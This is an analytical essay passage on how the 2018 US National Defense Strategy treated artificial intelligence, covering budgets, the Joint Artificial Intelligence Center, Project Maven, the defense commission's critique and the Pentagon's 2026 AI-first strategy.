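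De Roucy-Rochegonde acknowledges the evidence for the traditional view. The trench fighting in Ukraine would look familiar to a soldier from the Somme, and predictions that the airplane would win wars without ground troops, or that the atomic bomb would make war obsolete, proved wrong. She also reports two announcements from 2026. In April, Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. In June, a Ukrainian drone maker disclosed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier.

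She concludes that AI does change the nature of war, because it changes the people who wage it. Their judgment weakens as they hand tasks to machines, responsibility becomes hard to assign, and in the end they only approve what a system proposes. The evidence for weaker judgment is substantial, but her conclusion depends on a broad definition of "nature". On the narrower definition, a war that people wage for political ends is still war, even if their judgment is poor.

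In March 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the limits it set on military use of its models. Her most original argument is that a private firm had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability, and that war can hardly be an instrument of policy if the state does not control the means of waging it. However, governments have long depended on arms makers, and Hegseth's response suggests that the US government did not accept the veto.

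## AI among the strategy's priorities for modernization

Mattis's drafters set out what they wanted to buy under the heading "Modernize key capabilities". The Department of Defense intended the strategy to guide its budgets for fiscal years 2019 to 2023, and it named eight areas of investment:

1. **Nuclear forces:** new bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and the systems that command them
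2. **Space and cyberspace:** satellites and networks that can survive an attack or recover from one
3. **Command, communications and intelligence:** resilient networks, and better ways to gain and exploit information
4. **Missile defense:** layered defenses against regional missile threats and North Korean ballistic missiles
5. **Joint lethality in contested environments:** the ability to hit targets inside an enemy's air and missile defenses
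6. **Forward forces and bases:** units that can keep fighting under attack, and smaller, more scattered bases
7. **Advanced autonomous systems:** autonomy, AI and machine learning
8. **Logistics:** supplies stored near likely battlefields, transport, and maintenance that continues under attack

The National Defense Strategy lists its eight modernization priorities in unnumbered bullet points and does not rank them. Nuclear forces come first, and Mattis told senators in April 2018 that modernizing them was the department's "top priority". But AI's seventh place probably means little, since logistics comes last and few generals would call it the least important.

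The item on AI is a single sentence that promises to "invest broadly" to gain "competitive military advantages", without giving sums, uses or limits. None of the eight items includes a sum, but most of the others describe a military problem. The item on missile defense, for example, names North Korea, and the one on lethality describes the defenses that American forces must get through. The item on AI names a kind of technology without saying which military problem it should solve. The word "broadly" also does not help an official choose between two AI projects.

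AI could contribute to several of the other priority areas, such as intelligence and logistics, though the 2018 National Defense Strategy does not make the connection. In neighboring items, the strategy calls for adopting commercial AI quickly but also for logistics that do not depend on commercial firms, presumably because such firms might not keep delivering under fire.

### Integration over invention

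The argument that matters most for AI comes three pages later, in the part on reforming the department, where the strategy says that integrating a technology well counts for more than inventing it first. The Pentagon admitted that it was bad at this, describing itself as "over-optimized for exceptional performance" rather than for getting decisions and equipment to the troops on time. It wanted faster delivery, continuous adaptation and frequent upgrades.

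In a traditional weapons program, officials define detailed requirements first, and a contractor then builds to them for years. On page 11, the Department of Defense's *National Defense Strategy* calls instead for prototypes and experiments before anyone defines the requirements, and for more use of suppliers from outside the defense industry. It also recommends electronics and software that the military can replace routinely, rather than configurations that stay fixed for more than a decade. The passage does not mention AI, but its advice suits AI well because AI software can become outdated within months.

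For the same reason, the National Defense Strategy promises to hire data scientists and programmers "to use information, not simply manage it". It also calls for new partnerships with start-ups, small companies and universities.

For the National Security Innovation Base, the 2018 National Defense Strategy promised established defense companies enough predictability to plan long-term investments. It also promised to make entry easier for new or small vendors and to work with foreign partners.

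Experts disagreed about how far the Pentagon could rely on commercial AI. According to a Congressional Research Service report updated in November 2019, some thought it irresponsible to duplicate private research when companies take products 90 percent of the way to military use. Others saw serious barriers to transferring the technology to the military. Companies feared losing their intellectual property, and some AI firms objected to military work on ethical grounds.

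In November 2018, the bipartisan commission that Congress set up to review the strategy raised a more practical problem. Its report, *Providing for the Common Defense*, by Edelman, Fox and colleagues, agreed that rapid fielding matters most and welcomed the Pentagon's growing use of prototypes. But it found that troops often kept the prototypes without getting the training, maintenance and links to existing systems needed to make them useful for long. Fast delivery is therefore only part of integration, though it is easier to measure than the rest.

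The Commission was also more concerned about invention. It calculated that the United States spent $8.21 on research and development in 1996 for every dollar that China and Russia spent together, but only $1.06 in 2016. These figures include civilian as well as military research and are adjusted for purchasing power. A military that plans to adopt other people's inventions also needs companies willing and able to supply them, and the Commission reported that the Pentagon had lost roughly 17,000 prime vendors since 2011, which it blamed on insufficient and unpredictable funding.

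### What the Pentagon did next

Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, was the official most responsible for turning the strategy's list of technologies into a research program. On 10 April 2018 he told a conference in Washington that AI was still "an infant" (Broadway, 2018, *DoD Official Highlights Value of Artificial Intelligence to Future Warfare*). He thought AI might bring real advantages and did not want rivals alone to find them. He described AI as a new dimension of national security to add "without losing any others".

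By November, according to the Commission, Griffin's office had settled on ten priorities:

- hypersonics
- directed energy
- command, control and communications
- space offense and defense
- cybersecurity
- AI and machine learning
- missile defense
- quantum science and computing
- microelectronics
- nuclear modernization

The list combines the strategy's two lists. Hypersonics and directed energy, which were missing from the investment areas, reappear beside AI. Autonomy no longer has its own entry.

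Mattis defended the 2019 budget request before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 April 2018. He named AI among ten technologies needed to win future wars, slightly revising the strategy's list of eight (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Posture*, 2018). He gave numbers for conventional equipment, including 10 combat ships and 77 F-35 fighters, but none for AI. Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, saw only "the beginnings of investment" in AI and hypersonics.

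The official figures show how small the AI effort was beside the whole budget:

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defense budget request, excluding war operations | $617 billion | Fiscal year 2019 |
| Request for war operations | $69 billion | Fiscal year 2019 |
| Unclassified AI spending | Just over $600 million | Fiscal year 2016 |
| Unclassified AI spending | $927 million | Fiscal year 2020 |
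| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | $1.75 billion | Six years |
| AI programs at DARPA | $2 billion | Several years |

Unclassified AI spending in 2020 was less than 0.2 percent of the total request for the year before. The true share was probably higher, since these figures omit classified programs. The Congressional Research Service also warned that AI had no budget line of its own. The money was spread across programs with general titles and larger systems that contain some AI. A separate line might not help much, because it is hard to say how much of a drone's cost comes from its AI.

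The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to speed up the use of AI across the armed services. *The Findings and Recommendations of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2020) records that on 27 November 2018 the committee approved Lieutenant General John Shanahan's nomination as the center's director. The chairman interrupted a hearing on the Commission's criticisms to hold the vote because enough senators were present.

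The Center's job was close to what the drafters meant by integration. It would choose urgent problems, build prototypes with the people who would use them, and spread the successful ones. It would also provide shared data, software tools and cloud computing, so the services did not each have to start from nothing. DARPA and the military laboratories kept the longer-term research. Other parts of the department had to coordinate with the Center on any planned AI project costing more than $15 million a year.

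The Pentagon's AI strategy followed on 12 February 2019, a day after a White House executive order on AI, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). Mattis had left office six weeks earlier. Like his 2018 defense strategy, the AI strategy was classified and had a public summary.

The *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* supplies much of what the 2018 National Defense Strategy left out about AI. It defines AI as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence. It names China and Russia as heavy investors in military AI, a link the National Defense Strategy does not make. Its examples of uses are mostly support tasks, such as analyzing images, warning pilots and drivers of hidden dangers, predicting when parts will fail, and managing stocks of spares. The Department of Defense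 said it would use AI to "empower, not replace" its people, and promised to set out principles for lawful and ethical use.

### Project Maven and the effort already under way

The Pentagon was already working on AI when Mattis's strategy came out. It had launched Project Maven nine months earlier, in April 2017, to spare analysts hours of searching drone video by eye. Maven's first director called it the "spark that kindles the flame" for AI across the department.

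The military's AI effort began before the strategy. The military was already spending on AI in 2016, before Mattis took office. By April 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, algorithms were already speeding up the identification of targets in Iraq and Syria, and the strategy, then three months old, was too recent to have produced that.

Robert Work was still deputy secretary when Project Maven began, and Colby lists him among the leaders he reported to while drafting the strategy. Maven may have influenced the strategy's sentence on AI, though neither man is on record as saying so.

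It is harder to tell whether the strategy sped the work up. The Center and the AI strategy came afterwards, and the Pentagon planned to move Maven from its intelligence office to the Center as the first of its national projects. The AI strategy quotes the National Defense Strategy at the head of a chapter and repeats its warning about "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". Officials clearly found Mattis's document useful as a source of authority. But Congress also gave the Pentagon AI tasks in its 2019 defense act, and Mattis was separately pressing Trump on AI. Spending grew by about half between 2016 and 2020, but the totals for those two years don't show how much of the growth came after January 2018.

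### The Commission's verdict

The Commission's twelve members called the 2018 National Defense Strategy a "constructive first step". They supported its focus on China and Russia but concluded that it "does not adequately explain how we should get there".

Edelman and colleagues were most worried about operational concepts, which are detailed plans for how forces would use their weapons to solve a particular problem. Their model was the Cold War plan for stopping a larger Soviet army in Europe without nuclear weapons. Armored units would block the first wave while aircraft, missiles and artillery broke up the second and third. A plan like this helped the Pentagon and Congress see which weapons to buy. Edelman and colleagues wrote that comparable concepts for fighting China or Russia "do not appear to exist".

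The 2018 National Defense Strategy calls for new operational concepts on the same page as its item on AI. Ten months later, the Commission complained that it could not find any. Their absence matters a great deal for AI, because the strategy does not say what the military should use AI for. A concept for defending Taiwan might call for AI that finds ships, guides swarms of drones or keeps supplies moving, and each would need different data and suppliers.

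The Commission also found that the Pentagon "struggled to link objectives to operational concepts to capabilities to programs and resources". Officials had spread much of the new money evenly across the department so that "everybody wins".

The Commission said less about AI itself. It noted that rivals were investing enormously in AI and hypersonics, and said the United States was already behind in hypersonics, but did not say the same of AI. It feared that American superiority in Griffin's ten areas was shrinking or gone, without assessing AI separately. It wrote that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2025, whereas the Congressional Research Service gave the date in China's plan as 2030.

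It went further than Mattis's strategy by calling on policymakers to decide whether to pursue AI and lethal autonomous weapons without limit, hold them in reserve, negotiate arms control or seek a global ban on particular technologies. It also went further in warning that even if AI eventually changes warfare, the number of ships, aircraft and soldiers will still matter greatly in the near and medium term. It recommended a larger force and defense budgets that grow by 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation.

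One member, the defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich, thought his colleagues had made the same mistake as the Pentagon. In separate comments at the end of the report, he wrote that they recommended more submarines, air defenses and long-range weapons with almost no analysis of why those deserved priority. He also objected that several of their "operational challenges" were really capabilities or general tasks. He thought a challenge should be a specific problem posed by an enemy, such as defending American interests along the First Island Chain against China.

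The strategy's sentence on AI is flawed because "invest broadly" describes a capability but not the problem it should solve. Krepinevich's distinction between the two applies here, although he did not mention AI.

### Colby's defense

Colby, who had since moved to CNAS, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 29 January 2019. His testimony, *Addressing China and Russia's Emergence as Great Power Competitors* (Colby, 2019), explained how to win more clearly than the public summary does. He expected China or Russia to seize an ally's or partner's territory quickly, then make it too damaging to take back. American forces would have to resist from the first hours, without the control of air and sea they had against Iraq.

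He argued that the strategy's real strength was its "hard choices", including a decision to prepare for one major war before building the capacity for two. He said the classified version set out the specific operational problems. The 2020 budget, the first designed around the strategy from the start, would show whether the department was committed to it.

Colby conceded the Commission's main point, saying there was "little evidence" of meaningful progress on operational concepts and that Congress could not judge the budget properly without them. The admission is significant because he was the strategy's lead drafter, though it criticizes the department's follow-through more than the strategy itself.

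His list of what a good 2020 budget would buy did not include AI. He wanted long-range missiles, better-protected bases, more surveillance, and a mix of expensive weapons and cheaper ones that the military could accept losing. The closest items to AI were low-cost unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles. AI might make these more useful, but he did not assess whether it would help in a war over Taiwan or the Baltics, which was his test for spending.

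His emphasis on hard choices also fits poorly with Griffin's wish to add AI without giving up anything else. AI cost less than $1 billion a year, little enough that the Pentagon could avoid choosing between it and other priorities.

### The policy in 2026

The Pentagon continued to struggle with integrating AI. Ray, Forgey and Mathias, three reserve and National Guard officers, wrote in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Across the Seven Joint Functions* (2020) that the services were poorly placed to share best practices despite the strategy's emphasis on innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, who now holds Griffin's former research post, has said the department historically under-deployed AI. A new official has an obvious reason to criticize earlier efforts, but his complaint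 is about the use of AI, which Mattis's drafters had said would decide the contest.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, the department cites Trump's policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" and expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" (Department of War, 2026). Mattis's 2018 National Defense Strategy had predicted only that commercial technology would "ultimately" change the character of war.

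The memo was one of three that the department issued that day. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, calls the result an "AI-first" agenda. The first of its four courses of action is to free up testing of the most advanced American AI, according to AFCEA's *DOW To Become an 'AI-First' Warfighting Force*. One of its projects is GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to the department's 3 million personnel. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

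The 2018 National Defense Strategy called for faster adoption of technology in general and devoted one sentence to AI. Hegseth later made a much stronger form of its argument about integration in a separate AI strategy, which named projects to carry it out.

The White House is more selective in its science and technology strategy of August 2026, which makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea warfare and space. The White House seeks "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI, which it describes as rapidly evolving. This wording is close to Mattis's "competitive military advantages" and suggests that officials still doubt anyone can hold a long lead in AI. The White House also acknowledges that private companies have critical capabilities the government lacks.

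The same document addresses a version of the Commission's question about limits by telling agencies to assess where the United States should compete, where it should deny rivals an advantage, and where mutual restraint would serve it better. Its examples of restraint, none of which involves AI, are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on placing weapons of mass destruction in outer space.
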